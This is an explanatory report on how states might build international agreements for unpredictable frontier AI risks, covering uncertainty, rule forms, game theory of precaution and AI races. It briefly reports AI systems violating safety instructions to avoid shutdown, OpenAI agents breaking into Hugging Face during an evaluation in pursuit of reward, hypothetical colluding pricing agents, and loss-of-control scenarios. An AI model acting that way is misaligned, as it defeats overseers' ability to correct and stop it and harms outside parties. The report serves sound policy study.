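# Developing international agreements, principles and norms to manage unpredictable AI risks

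## What unpredictable AI risks are, and the kinds of international rule

Unpredictable AI risks are possible harms from artificial intelligence (AI) whose probability, timing or form nobody can estimate reliably. Examples include an AI model helping an amateur make a biological weapon, or a system escaping its operators' ability to stop it. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), experts interpret the evidence very differently, with some placing severe dangers decades away and others within a few years.

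Governments have begun to write joint rules for unpredictable AI risks because both the technology and its effects cross borders. The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (published by the Government of the Netherlands, 2026) says that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone. The United Nations (2026) described governments as making consequential decisions "under great uncertainty". Officials speak of an evidence dilemma: if governments act early, they must rely on weak evidence, but if they wait for strong evidence, they may act too late.

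### Frontier AI

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A general-purpose model can write, program, translate and answer scientific questions, whereas a narrow one does a single task, such as playing chess or ranking search results. Engineers build a general-purpose model by training a neural network, a large web of adjustable numerical connections, on huge quantities of text, images and code. Training adjusts these connections to improve the model's outputs, so engineers do not write the rules it follows. As a result, even developers often struggle to predict which abilities a model will acquire and how it will behave (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026, *International AI Safety Report 2026*). Many recent systems are also agents, which plan and act through software tools with little supervision.

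Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). The largest training runs had probably passed 10^26 FLOP by 2025. The compute used in the largest runs has grown about fivefold a year, and five more years at that pace would multiply it by roughly 3,000.

Few organisations can afford to build notable AI models. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a body of 40 scientists that the UN General Assembly created, counted 59 notable models from institutions in the United States in 2025, 35 from China and 13 from the rest of the world. Private firms built 91% of that year's notable models. Most countries that an AI failure could hurt therefore have no developer of their own to regulate.

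### Risk, uncertainty and harms that nobody has imagined

Bengio and colleagues define risk as the combination of the probability and the severity of a harm. For a familiar hazard an analyst can simply multiply the two:

expected harm = probability × severity

A motor insurer does this every day, because years of claims show how often drivers of a given age crash and what the repairs cost.

In 1921 the economist Frank Knight called such cases "uncertainty", meaning that people have no sound basis for odds. He kept "risk" for situations in which people know the odds, either from calculation, as with dice, or from a long record, as with car crashes. The difference matters when someone tries to multiply the probability of an accident by its harm. Suppose that an accident would kill a million people, and that honest estimates of its yearly probability run from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 10. Expected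 deaths then lie anywhere between 100 and 100,000 a year, and a government could use that range to justify almost any policy.

Much of the worry about frontier AI is about uncertainty in Knight's sense. In 2025 several companies released new models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons, though the companies had no probability to act on. Forecasters who do give probabilities disagree. In a pilot study that Bengio and colleagues cite, AI forecasting experts gave a median chance of 20% that, in the next few years, AI would make six years' worth of progress in two. Superforecasters, who are generalists skilled at prediction, gave 8%.

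Some theorists reject Knight's distinction altogether. The statistician Leonard Savage argued in the 1950s that anyone who chooses consistently between bets reveals a probability, even with little evidence for it. That may be right for one person making one decision, but in a negotiation each delegation may arrive with its own figure, and there is no claims record to show which is closest.

There are also harms that nobody has thought of. Chemists introduced chlorofluorocarbons around 1930 as safe coolants for refrigerators, and it was 1974 before Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out that these gases could destroy the ozone layer. Before then, no expert could have estimated the odds of this happening, because nobody had thought of it. "Unpredictable risk" covers both uncertain and unimagined harms, so "risk" here has its everyday meaning rather than Knight's.

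### Where prediction fails

It is hard to predict which capabilities AI systems will develop. Overall performance tends to improve steadily, but individual skills can appear abruptly. For example, language models' scores on adding large numbers jumped once researchers prompted them to work step by step, rather than rising gradually as the models grew. Researchers still dispute how unpredictable such jumps are and whether better methods could forecast them.

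People may also foresee a capability correctly but misjudge when it will arrive. Researchers test AI models on FrontierMath, a collection of hard mathematics problems. Experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute gave even odds that models would solve 75% of FrontierMath's undergraduate-level problems by 2030. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reported that the top score had already reached 88% in 2026, up from 19% in January 2025. The forecast and the reported score may not cover the same set of problems, so the forecasters may have been less wrong than they seem. AI systems also reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad well before many experts had expected.

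A known AI capability may still cause harm in an unexpected way. AI agents increasingly interact with other AI agents, and the panel warns of miscoordination, conflict and collusion among them, risks it describes as poorly understood. For instance, the pricing agents of two rival shops, each harmless alone, might settle on high prices that neither owner asked for, and testing each agent separately would not reveal this.

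Finally, the effects of AI depend on how people and governments respond to it. In the United States, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI has fallen by roughly 15% relative to others, while Danish data show effects near zero on employment, hours and wages. The panel takes this as evidence that one technology can have different results under different institutions, though the comparison is loose because the American figure covers only young workers in exposed jobs. How governments will react is no easier to predict. Governments and companies have not agreed on the risks, the safeguards or who should set them, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026).

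### What makes a harm severe

Severity depends on scale, on spread and on whether anyone can undo the damage. Scale is the number of deaths and injuries or the amount of money lost. Spread is how far a harm reaches across borders and sectors. It is a particular concern with AI because over a billion people use conversational systems every week, and many of those systems run on the same few models, so a flaw in one model appears at once everywhere that model is used. Damage can also be hard to undo, because a developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained network, cannot recall the copies the way a carmaker recalls faulty cars.

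Three groups of risk could reach this level.

Misuse is the deliberate use of AI to cause harm. Testers recently used a frontier model to find a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The flaw let a remote attacker crash a machine with two malformed data packets. Finding such a flaw allows defenders to repair it or attackers to exploit it. On CyberGym, which tests whether AI agents can reproduce known vulnerabilities in real software, the best success rate rose from 22.6% to 83.1% in about a year.

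Loss of control means that people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an AI system. Bengio and colleagues also require that there be no clear path to regaining control, and they judged in February 2026 that the systems of the time lacked the capabilities for such a loss of control. Five months later, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI wrote that there is no scientific guarantee that AI agents will obey instructions, and that some systems had violated their safety instructions in laboratory settings to avoid shutdown. These judgements are compatible, because operators can still switch off a model that disobeys in a laboratory.

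Systemic disruption comes from widespread use of AI, even when nobody misuses it and it doesn't malfunction. For example, many workers might lose their jobs within a short time, or people might rely on AI advice until their own judgement weakens. The European Union's AI Act uses "systemic risk" differently, to mean large-scale harm from the most capable general-purpose models, which would include harm from misuse and loss of control.

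### Planning for several futures

According to the OECD's *The future of artificial intelligence* (2024), advances in generative AI, which produces text and images, surprised many people in late 2022, although some researchers had foreseen them. The OECD (Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development) is an association of mostly wealthy democracies. In 2023 it set up an Expert Group on AI Futures, an early attempt to plan for several possible futures. The AI researcher Stuart Russell, Francesca Rossi of IBM and the German official Michael Schönstein chaired the group.

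The group began with a survey in which members scored 131 possible benefits, risks and solutions from 0 to 10 for importance and actionability. Importance combined the size of an effect with its likelihood. Actionability measured how far a group of like-minded countries could change the outcome if the political will existed. OECD staff also calculated how much the members disagreed about each item. They then used the items in the top fifth for importance and the upper half for actionability to sketch desirable and undesirable futures. In the desirable futures, countries co-operate on safe AI and control the training of high-risk models, while in the undesirable ones, international competition drives safety standards down and prevents shared rules. Later exercises aimed to find policies that would steer towards the desirable futures and away from the undesirable ones.

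By August 2024, the OECD's list contained 21 benefits, 38 risks and 66 policy options (OECD, 2024). The published version, *Assessing potential future artificial intelligence risks, benefits and policy imperatives* (2024), cut each category to ten. Its policy priorities include "red lines", which prohibit certain uses or behaviours of AI whatever their benefits. In *AI's potential futures*, the OECD argues for starting early because some trends would be difficult or impossible to reverse later.

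Some members of the group saw a weakness in the method. They said that people favour what they already know, and that the survey dealt much more with the impact of AI than with its speed. Experts also cannot list harms that none of them has imagined.

A follow-up left the lists behind. Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, describe four paths, and they pair each with a precedent:

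- Progress stalls, as the speed of passenger aircraft did after 1960.
- Progress slows, like the discovery of antibiotics once chemists had found the easy ones.
- Progress continues, like the doubling of computing power on chips about every two years.
- Progress accelerates, like DNA sequencing between 2000 and 2020.

On the last path, AI systems match or surpass people at cognitive work by 2030. The OECD's analysts consider all four paths plausible. GO-Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* presents the British government's own scenarios as tools for stress-testing policy, not as predictions. Negotiators can use scenarios the same way, by asking whether a draft rule would still make sense on each path.

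### The forms a rule can take

States can write down what they want from one another in several forms, and the words for these are easy to confuse. Road traffic has an example of each.

| Form | What it is | Example from the road | Who can make it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principle | A broad statement of what actors should aim at, which leaves the means to them | Drive with due care | Anyone, from a company to an international organisation |
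| Good practice | A way of working that experience or expert opinion recommends | Stay two seconds behind the car in front | Practitioners, trade associations, regulators |
| Norm | A shared expectation of how actors should behave, whether or not anyone has written it down | Take turns where two lanes merge | No single actor: it exists once enough of them expect it of each other |
| Standard | A detailed specification, usually technical, against which inspectors can check conduct or products | The Isofix specification for child-seat mounts | Standards bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization, regulators, groups of firms |
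| Soft law | Written international commitments that are not legally binding | The UN General Assembly's target of halving road deaths by 2030 | States and international organisations, sometimes with companies |
| Treaty | A written agreement between states that is binding in international law | The 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, under which member states accept each other's driving licences | States, sometimes with bodies such as the European Union |

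The categories overlap because some describe a rule's content and others its legal force. A declaration of principles by several governments, such as the Paris Declaration of 2026, is soft law. The principles would bind those governments if they were put into a treaty. A standard is usually voluntary until a law or contract requires it. Diplomats can announce a norm but cannot create one by drafting it. A treaty does not have to prohibit anything. *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026) uses the word for an agreement to establish a new intergovernmental body.

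### From 2019 to December 2026

- **May 2019:** OECD governments adopted the OECD AI Principles.
- **November 2021:** UNESCO's member states adopted a recommendation on the ethics of AI.
- **November 2023:** Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where governments commissioned the *International AI Safety Report*.
- **May 2024:** At a second summit, in Seoul, AI companies signed voluntary safety commitments.
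- **September 2024:** The Council of Europe opened for signature a treaty on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law.
- **February 2025:** France hosted a summit in Paris, where the United States and Britain declined to sign the closing statement.
- **August 2025:** The UN General Assembly created its scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance.
- **February 2026:** India hosted the AI Impact Summit.
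- **1 July 2026:** The UN released the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report*.
- **6–7 July 2026:** Governments met in Geneva for the first Global Dialogue.
- **16 July 2026:** Russia, Brazil and 27 other countries signed the agreement founding the World AI Cooperation Organisation, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026).
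- **10 November 2026:** The Government of the Netherlands published the Paris Declaration.
- **21 November 2026:** UN-backed talks on autonomous weapons ended with two more years of discussion and no firm rules, according to Associated Press' *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026).
- **December 2026:** The second Global Dialogue was five months away, with New York as the venue.

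## Deciding whether a risk needs international agreement

International agreements take years to negotiate and limit what governments may do afterwards, so states have good reason to ask first whether a risk calls for one. The case for agreement on frontier AI rests on five premises:

1. An AI failure could do severe harm that nobody can undo.
2. The harm could cross borders.
3. Governments that wait for proof may act too late.
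4. States acting alone will take too little precaution.
5. Joint rules can lead them to take more.

The case fails if any of the five premises is false. For example, if the harm stayed inside one country, that country's law could deal with it, however severe it was. Critics have disputed every premise, and some of their objections hold for some AI risks but not others.

### Severe harm without reliable odds

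The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that governments should build policy around the worst outcomes. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they argue that AI will spread through society gradually, as earlier general-purpose technologies did. They accept that terrorists may find AI useful for making biological weapons. But they call catastrophic misalignment, in which an advanced system causes disaster by acting against its developers' intentions, a "speculative" risk. By this they mean that the true risk may be zero and that research could show whether it is. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, before further measurements resolved the uncertainty.

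Narayanan and Kapoor also reject forecasters' probabilities of AI catastrophe. Like Knight, they trust probabilities only when a long record or a precise model supports them, and AI catastrophe has neither. The forecasters' probabilities are therefore personal judgements, which often differ by orders of magnitude. Narayanan and Kapoor think a liberal state shouldn't restrict people's freedom based on beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

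The law professor Matthew Tokson disagrees in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* (2024). He points out that governments have long acted on dangers they could only estimate, such as pandemics and climate change. He also thinks that the estimates for AI have some basis. An analyst can estimate the risk of extinction by AI by multiplying the probabilities of three steps: somebody builds a system more capable than people, its goals conflict with human interests, and it displaces humanity. Each step has partial precedents, including AI systems that have misbehaved and species that died out when a more capable one arrived.

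Multiplying the estimates for the three steps helps less than it seems to, because if honest estimates for each step run from 10% to 90%, their product runs from 0.1% to 73%. Tokson also says that most AI experts put the chance of human extinction, or something equivalent, at 10% or more, but in a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, between 38% and 51% did so, depending on the question.

His first point is stronger. Severe harm only has to be credible to justify precautions, and Narayanan and Kapoor don't rule it out. They mainly dispute the remedy. They want governments to invest in resilience, a society's capacity to absorb a shock and recover from it. Examples are securing the software of hospitals and power grids, and screening orders for synthetic DNA. These measures help whether or not an attack involves AI, and a country can begin them on its own.

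### Harm that crosses borders

A country can handle an AI risk alone if an ideal national law, perfectly enforced at home, would keep its people safe from that risk.

| Risk | Would an ideal national law be enough? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Biased software for hiring or welfare claims | Yes | The employer or agency is subject to the country's own courts |
| Accidents with AI in cars or hospitals | Mostly | National regulators can refuse unsafe products, including imports |
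| Sudden loss of jobs | Mostly | Governments control their own taxes, benefits and training, though not foreign competition |
| Cyberattacks that use AI | Partly | Defenders can repair systems at home, but the attacker may be abroad |
| A biological weapon made with AI's help | No | An epidemic can start in any country and spread to the rest |
| Loss of control of a frontier system | No | The developer may be in another country |

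Narayanan and Kapoor would move more risks towards the top of this table. They argue that AI accidents mainly hurt the country that allowed them, so each government already has a motive to regulate. They compare AI with nuclear power rather than nuclear weapons. States raced to build the weapons but not power stations, because people living near the stations bore the danger and objected.

Nuclear power is an awkward example, however, because fallout from the 1986 Chernobyl explosion in Soviet Ukraine drifted so far that Britain restricted the sale of sheep from parts of Wales until 2012. AI accidents can spread across borders even more easily. Just Security's *Governing AI Agents Globally* notes that many AI agents act online, so their errors can damage systems in other countries. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, another company's platform for sharing AI models, during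 a cybersecurity evaluation. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, cite the incident as evidence that AI systems knowingly break rules in pursuit of reward. Narayanan and Kapoor expect developers to catch dangerous behaviour in testing, but in this case the test caused harm outside the developer's systems. Their argument about local accidents also leaves out deliberate misuse and military AI.

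International law already covers some of these risks. According to Just Security, states arguably have a duty of care to prevent or reduce harm that AI agents on their territory cause abroad. But a state is usually responsible only for harm it could have foreseen, and an AI agent's actions may be neither foreseeable nor attributable to any state. Existing law is therefore weakest for unpredictable risks, which strengthens the case for new commitments.

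A country that builds resilience still needs other countries' help. If one country's DNA suppliers screen their orders, a terrorist can try a supplier in a country that doesn't require screening. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves support greater international co-operation on AI, however AI develops.

### The evidence dilemma

The evidence dilemma makes waiting risky, but a government that acts early may spend money and forgo benefits to prevent something that was never going to happen.

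The British scholar David Collingridge described a similar problem in 1980, now known as the Collingridge dilemma. Early in a technology's life, people can change it easily but don't yet know what it will do. By the time they know, industries and habits have formed around it, and changing it is slow and expensive. Oil companies began adding lead to petrol in the 1920s, for example, and drivers in some countries could still buy leaded petrol for their cars until 2021.

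Collingridge's dilemma, often cited in support of early regulation, is equally a warning about it, because regulators who act early have more power than knowledge. Waiting makes sense if good evidence will arrive before serious harm does, and if precautions will still work when the evidence arrives. Both conditions usually hold for hiring software, because complaints accumulate and a regulator can order changes and compensation. The second fails for a dangerous model whose weights a developer has published, because nobody can recall the copies. The first may fail for loss of control over AI, since the clearest evidence might be the event itself. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) describes the same problem in climate policy, where the best way to learn where a dangerous threshold lies is to get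 closer to it, and by then it may be too late to stop.

Governments can make this dilemma less severe by gathering evidence first. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend transparency requirements for developers, reports of AI failures, protection for whistleblowers and more money for research on risks. The UN's scientific panel on AI collects evidence across borders. These measures do little harm if the danger turns out not to exist. But reports of past failures provide little evidence about a kind of disaster that has never happened.

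Another objection is that early rules may be bad and hard to change. Narayanan and Kapoor worry that laws will fix categories before anyone understands the technology. A law that labels all AI in insurance "high-risk" would treat software that reads scanned forms the same as software that rejects claims. A law written before companies commonly built products on other firms' models might make the wrong firm responsible for a failure.

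In a follow-up essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), Kapoor and Narayanan describe how the United States once restricted exports of encryption software, which scrambles messages so that outsiders can't read them. Officials feared that criminals would use it. The government also proposed giving itself access to private communications and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released such software. Courts and officials later rolled back the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. If the restrictions had been part of a treaty, the American government would probably have needed other countries' consent to change them.

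This objection is therefore more serious for treaties than for national laws, and most serious for detailed rules. A duty to tell other governments about a dangerous accident can still work after big changes in technology, while a list of prohibited model designs probably can't. Waiting also removes some options, because companies keep investing and customers come to depend on their products. Narayanan and Kapoor say their examples are reasons for flexible regulation, not for having none.

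### Precaution and its own risks

The precautionary principle is the best-known rule for acting without proof. Its moderate form appears in the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a UN conference in 1992. Under this form, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures when there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage. The strong form requires those who create a risk to prove that their activity is safe, and it calls for regulation even when nobody can show that significant harm is likely.

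In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2003) rejects the strong form of the principle because it leads "in no directions at all". Every option carries some risk, including doing nothing, so the principle forbids all of them. For example, banning advanced AI from biological research might prevent an engineered epidemic, but it might also delay a vaccine against a natural one. A regulator who had to rule out both dangers could neither ban this use of AI nor allow it.

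Tokson proposes a more definite rule, maximin, which is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Suppose releasing a model without tests could bring a country anything from a gain of 100 to a loss of 1,000, while testing it first could bring anything from a gain of 90 to a loss of 50. Under maximin, the country would test the model first, and it wouldn't need to estimate any probabilities to decide.

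John Rawls, the philosopher who made the maximin rule famous, thought it suited only situations in which people have no reliable odds, care little about what they give up by playing safe, and could face outcomes they could hardly accept if they chose otherwise. Frontier AI plausibly meets the first and last conditions. Whether it meets the second depends on the precaution. Testing for a few weeks means giving up little, so maximin supports it. A general ban would sacrifice medical and economic gains that people care about a great deal, so maximin gives much weaker guidance on a ban. Sunstein's objection is similarly limited, because it defeats a demand for zero risk but not a precaution that gives up little to guard against a very large risk.

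Governments should also need more evidence for more demanding precautions. The journalist Derek Thompson has argued that AI's abilities emerge in ways that surprise even developers, and that this justifies "extraordinary" government action, such as stopping companies from selling dangerous products. Kapoor and Narayanan reply that a measure should need stronger justification if it addresses harm that nobody has yet demonstrated, stronger still if it burdens people who aren't directly responsible for the harm, and even stronger if it also bypasses normal lawmaking. By this standard, requiring every developer to obtain a licence needs much stronger justification than requiring them to report accidents.

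### Why states acting alone do too little

Precaution against a shared danger is a public good because it benefits everyone, including those who contribute nothing. Each state is therefore tempted to free-ride by leaving the work to others. How strong this temptation is depends partly on what the states know.

Two states can each buy precaution at a cost of 1 per unit, where a unit might be an extra month of safety testing. A catastrophe would cost each state 8.

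Suppose first that both states know two units will prevent the catastrophe. If one state supplies a unit, the other can spend 1 to avoid losing 8, so it gains 7 by supplying the second. Neither state has a reason to break its word, because it would then bring the catastrophe on itself.

Now suppose that the number of units needed is equally likely to be anything from 1 to 10. Each extra unit lowers the chance of catastrophe by one tenth:

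value of a unit to the state that buys it = 0.1 × 8 = 0.8

value of a unit to both states together = 0.1 × 16 = 1.6

A unit costs 1, which is more than it is worth to the state that buys it but less than it is worth to the two states together. Neither state buys any, and each loses 8. If each had bought five units, both would have been safe and each would have spent 5.

If both states knew that they needed all ten units, each would gain by supplying five when the other did, because spending 5 would avoid a loss of 8. The precaution is therefore not simply too expensive. The incentive disappears when the states don't know how many units they need, because any single unit is unlikely to be the one that prevents the disaster. Uncertainty about the damage doesn't have this effect. If each state might lose either 4 or 12, with equal odds, the average loss is still 8 and the calculation doesn't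 change.

When the threshold is known, the states are in what game theorists call a coordination game, in which each side wants to do its part as long as the other does. When the threshold is unknown, they are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by holding back whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither held back. Adding states makes the dilemma worse. With ten states, a unit would be worth 8 to the group but still only 0.8 to the state that bought it.

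Frontier AI looks more like the case where the threshold is unknown, because nobody knows how much testing, security or delay would prevent a loss of control. A government that does a little more can't tell whether the extra effort has prevented one or achieved nothing.

### Experiments with uncertain thresholds

The economists Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg tested this reasoning in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012). They recruited 400 students in Magdeburg, Germany, and put them in groups of ten. The researchers had climate change in mind but didn't tell the students.

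Each player had €11 to spend on poker chips for the group. A player's first ten chips cost €0.10 each and the next ten cost €1 each. Every chip earned each member €0.05. If the group bought too few chips, every member lost €15, partly from a separate fund of €20. Before deciding what to give, players proposed a group target and pledged a personal contribution, but neither was binding.

Some groups knew that they needed exactly 150 chips, or 15 from each player, which cost each player €6. Others knew the threshold but not the damage, which could be anything from €10 to €20. A third set knew the damage but not the threshold, which could be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips. The last set knew neither. A computerised spinning wheel picked any unknown figure after the players had paid.

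Groups that knew the threshold avoided catastrophe in 18 of 20 games, including all ten games in which the damage was uncertain. Groups that didn't know the threshold failed in all 20 of their games. They gave about 80 chips on average, compared with more than 150 in the other groups.

Groups that didn't know the threshold failed even though they had proposed higher targets than groups that knew it (about 167 chips, compared with 150) and their players had pledged slightly more. About four in five of these players gave less than they had pledged, whereas 98% of players who knew the threshold gave at least what they had pledged. In a questionnaire, players who didn't know the threshold said they had used their proposals to encourage others to give. An ambitious declaration on AI safety likewise doesn't show that its signatories will do what they have declared.

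How precisely must the players know the threshold? The theory gives an answer. In the two-state example, a unit repays its buyer as long as fewer than eight numbers are equally likely, because the damage of 8 divided by the cost of 1 is 8. In the chip game, a buyer gets back €0.05 of the €1 that an expensive chip costs:

widest range at which co-operation pays = 15 ÷ (1 − 0.05) ≈ 15.8 chips

Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, tested this prediction with ten groups for each of five ranges, all centred on 150.

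| Threshold | Groups that gave enough to be certain of safety | Players who gave at least what they had pledged |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

Co-operation broke down between a range of 10 chips and a range of 20, as the theory predicted. In the 145-to-155 games, the six groups that weren't certain to escape still had at least a 30% chance of doing so. The results for the narrowest and widest cases match those of 2012 exactly, so the two papers probably share those groups and aren't fully independent evidence.

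Hurlstone and colleagues found a weaker effect. They put 240 people at the University of Western Australia into groups of six and let them contribute over ten rounds, so players could respond to one another. On average, groups had a 90% chance of avoiding catastrophe when they knew the threshold and a 42% chance when it could lie anywhere from $0 to $240.

Halfway through the game, some groups received an unexpected warning that narrowed the range. A vague warning (a range of $84 to $156) didn't help. A precise one ($108 to $132) raised the chance of success to 61%, though with only ten groups in each condition the gain wasn't statistically significant. Groups with the precise warning could have eliminated the risk for $22 a player, but only two of the ten did. Most contributed about $20 a player, which left a large risk.

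Even these games may be too optimistic a model for AI, because the players knew the odds of each possible threshold and governments don't. In experiments that also hid the odds, groups found it particularly hard to co-operate.

### From the laboratory to governments

Most of the people in these experiments weren't diplomats. Martin, Timmons and Lunn (2026) reviewed 165 sources on climate games in *How well do economic games model collective climate action* and found that 92 studies used only students. Just 21 included groups of particular interest, such as policy-makers or people whose work depends on the climate. Calzolari, Casari and Ghidoni, who ran a climate experiment of their own, add that laboratory players are individuals rather than nations, play in small groups, and communicate in ways that hardly resemble real negotiations.

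Using students may matter less than it seems. *Replication of "Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior" by Joshua Kertzer* (Guntermann and Lenz, 2022) re-examines a comparison of how political elites and ordinary citizens responded to the same experiments. The two groups differed significantly in only 19 of 162 comparisons. But Guntermann and Lenz warn that many of the experiments may have failed to influence either group, in which case the similarity would be weak evidence that elites and citizens respond alike.

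The structure of the game is a bigger problem. Martin and colleagues list several ways it differs from climate policy, and these differences apply to AI as well. Players usually start with no shared history, whereas governments have decades of rivalry or trust behind them. Players mostly co-operate by paying into a fund, while taking precautions with AI would often mean not doing something profitable. Many games also have one sharp threshold for disaster, but AI might have several, or the danger might rise gradually without any threshold.

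Some of these differences make agreement harder for states than for students. The players in Magdeburg had equal wealth and faced equal losses, but states differ widely in both. Other differences favour states, which can negotiate for years, build institutions and penalise those that break their word. The exact numbers therefore don't apply to states, but the reason the players failed probably does. Fear of a disaster motivates people poorly when nobody can tell whether their own contribution will make a difference. Climate diplomacy fits this explanation. In 2009 governments agreed to keep warming below 2°C, and then pledged emissions cuts that were too small to do so.

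### Races between states

Besides doing too little to reduce a danger, states may add to it by competing. In an AI race, governments or companies take fewer precautions because they fear that a rival will get ahead.

Many American leaders describe AI as a race with China. President Donald Trump has written that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" In 2024 a commission that advises Congress proposed a programme to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), modelled on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. AGI means AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent people.

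Rendall and colleagues see three dangers in such a race. First, a country that starts one may lose it. Second, the race may cause a war. Governments can count missiles but not AI capabilities, so two rivals might both expect to win a fight, and a state that expected to fall behind might strike first. Taiwan, whose status China disputes, makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, which adds to the tension. Third, developers in a hurry may lose control of a system more intelligent than they are, in which case every country loses, including the one in the lead.

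The paper acknowledges several doubts. The political scientist James Fearon argues that relatively simple countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even from superintelligent AI, which would make a decisive victory unlikely. Others think spies would soon erase any lead. It is also unclear whether both sides are racing, since China does not yet appear determined to reach superintelligence first.

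Narayanan and Kapoor are more sceptical. They find no clear sign that talk of a race has slowed AI regulation in either country, and they note that American state legislatures introduced 700 AI bills in 2024. They also see no rush to deploy AI carelessly. They accept, however, that talk of a race has focused on developing models. Their argument therefore largely leaves out the danger of losing control, which could arise during development, before customers use the system.

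An example with invented numbers shows why a government might join a race it fears. Suppose that winning is worth 10 to a state, and that losing control of AI is worth −100 to every state. The chance of losing control is 20% if one of two rivals races alone and 23% if both race.

- If the rival holds back, a state that races gains 10 but adds an expected loss of 20. It does better to hold back too.
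- If the rival races, the state faces an expected loss of 20 even if it holds back. By joining, it adds only 3 to that loss and gets an even chance of the prize, worth 5. It does better to race.

This is a coordination game, so each government would hold back if it could be sure that the other would. The race becomes a prisoner's dilemma when both governments believe the chance of losing control is only 5% if one races and 6% if both do. Racing alone then brings a gain of 10 and an expected loss of 5, while if both race, each has an expected gain of 5 and an expected loss of 6. Each government therefore races whatever the other does, and both end up slightly worse off than if neither had raced.

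Two governments with the same interests may find restraint easy or almost impossible, depending on how dangerous they think AI is. If one puts the risk at 20% and the other at 5%, the first can't count on the second to hold back. It therefore helps if governments agree on the size of the danger before they agree on rules.

### What joint rules can change

Joint rules can help most directly when states are already willing to act and need only assurance that others will too. In the first version of the race, each government wants to hold back as long as the other does, so credible information about what the other is doing might be enough for both to hold back.

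Information alone doesn't solve a prisoner's dilemma, because countries also need an incentive to comply. Barrett (2013), in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*, explains that when the benefit of avoiding a known threshold is large enough, "nature herself enforces an agreement", because any country that cheats suffers the disaster too. When nobody knows the threshold, fear of the disaster no longer enforces the agreement. Negotiators can still choose a limit, such as one on training compute, but exceeding it doesn't by itself cause a catastrophe, so countries have to create the incentive themselves. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out the gases that damage the ozone layer, did so by restricting trade with countries outside it.

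Kapoor and Narayanan doubt that any incentive could stop dangerous AI capabilities from spreading. Nuclear weapons depend on enriched uranium, which is hard to make and easier to control, but AI has no equivalent bottleneck. The main techniques are widely known, and Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that rivals can match the most advanced capabilities within months. To prevent this, governments would have to control published models, then access to commercial ones, and perhaps the movement of researchers. Political scientist Ian Bremmer and AI executive Mustafa Suleyman favour strong international governance, but their *Building Blocks for AI Governance* (2023) similarly warns that one defection could let a dangerous model escape.

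These are good reasons to doubt any agreement whose success depends on keeping AI capabilities in a few hands indefinitely. They are weaker reasons to doubt agreements to test models before release, share warnings or help a country under attack, because those agreements do some good even if several states stay out. A delay of a few months can also be useful. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that testing before release could give defenders time to prepare for a new capability, though they would rather put most of the effort into resilience.

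Uncertainty can also make agreement easier. In 1985 the economists Geoffrey Brennan and James Buchanan argued that people behind a "veil of uncertainty", who can't tell how a rule will affect them in particular, have a reason to choose one that is fair to everybody. The political scientist Oran Young later applied the idea to bargaining between states. Suppose two countries are negotiating a duty to warn each other about AI accidents. If neither knows which will have the first accident, each might have to give the warning or might need to receive it, so both have a reason to want a fair and workable rule. After an accident, the country at fault would prefer a weaker rule.

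This is consistent with the threshold experiments, where players were less willing to contribute because they didn't know how much precaution would be enough, whereas states behind the veil are more willing to accept the same terms because they don't know who will gain or lose. Both kinds of uncertainty may apply to AI, in which case states could agree on rules quite readily and then do too little to carry them out.

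Governments are less certain how they would be affected by some AI rules than by others. No government knows where the next serious accident will happen or whom it will hurt, so rules on warnings and emergency help should be relatively easy to agree on. Governments do know which countries have frontier developers, and therefore which countries would bear the burden of a limit on training. The United States and China already know their interests on that question, so uncertainty gives them little reason to compromise.

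## Building a shared assessment of the evidence

If one government puts the chance of losing control of AI at 5% and another puts it at 20%, they will want different rules, and each has reason to distrust the other's figure. If American scientists reported that Chinese laboratories should slow down, the Chinese government would suspect a commercial motive, and the US government would suspect the same if Chinese scientists reported this about American laboratories. Both governments would find it harder to dismiss an assessment that their own scientists helped write.

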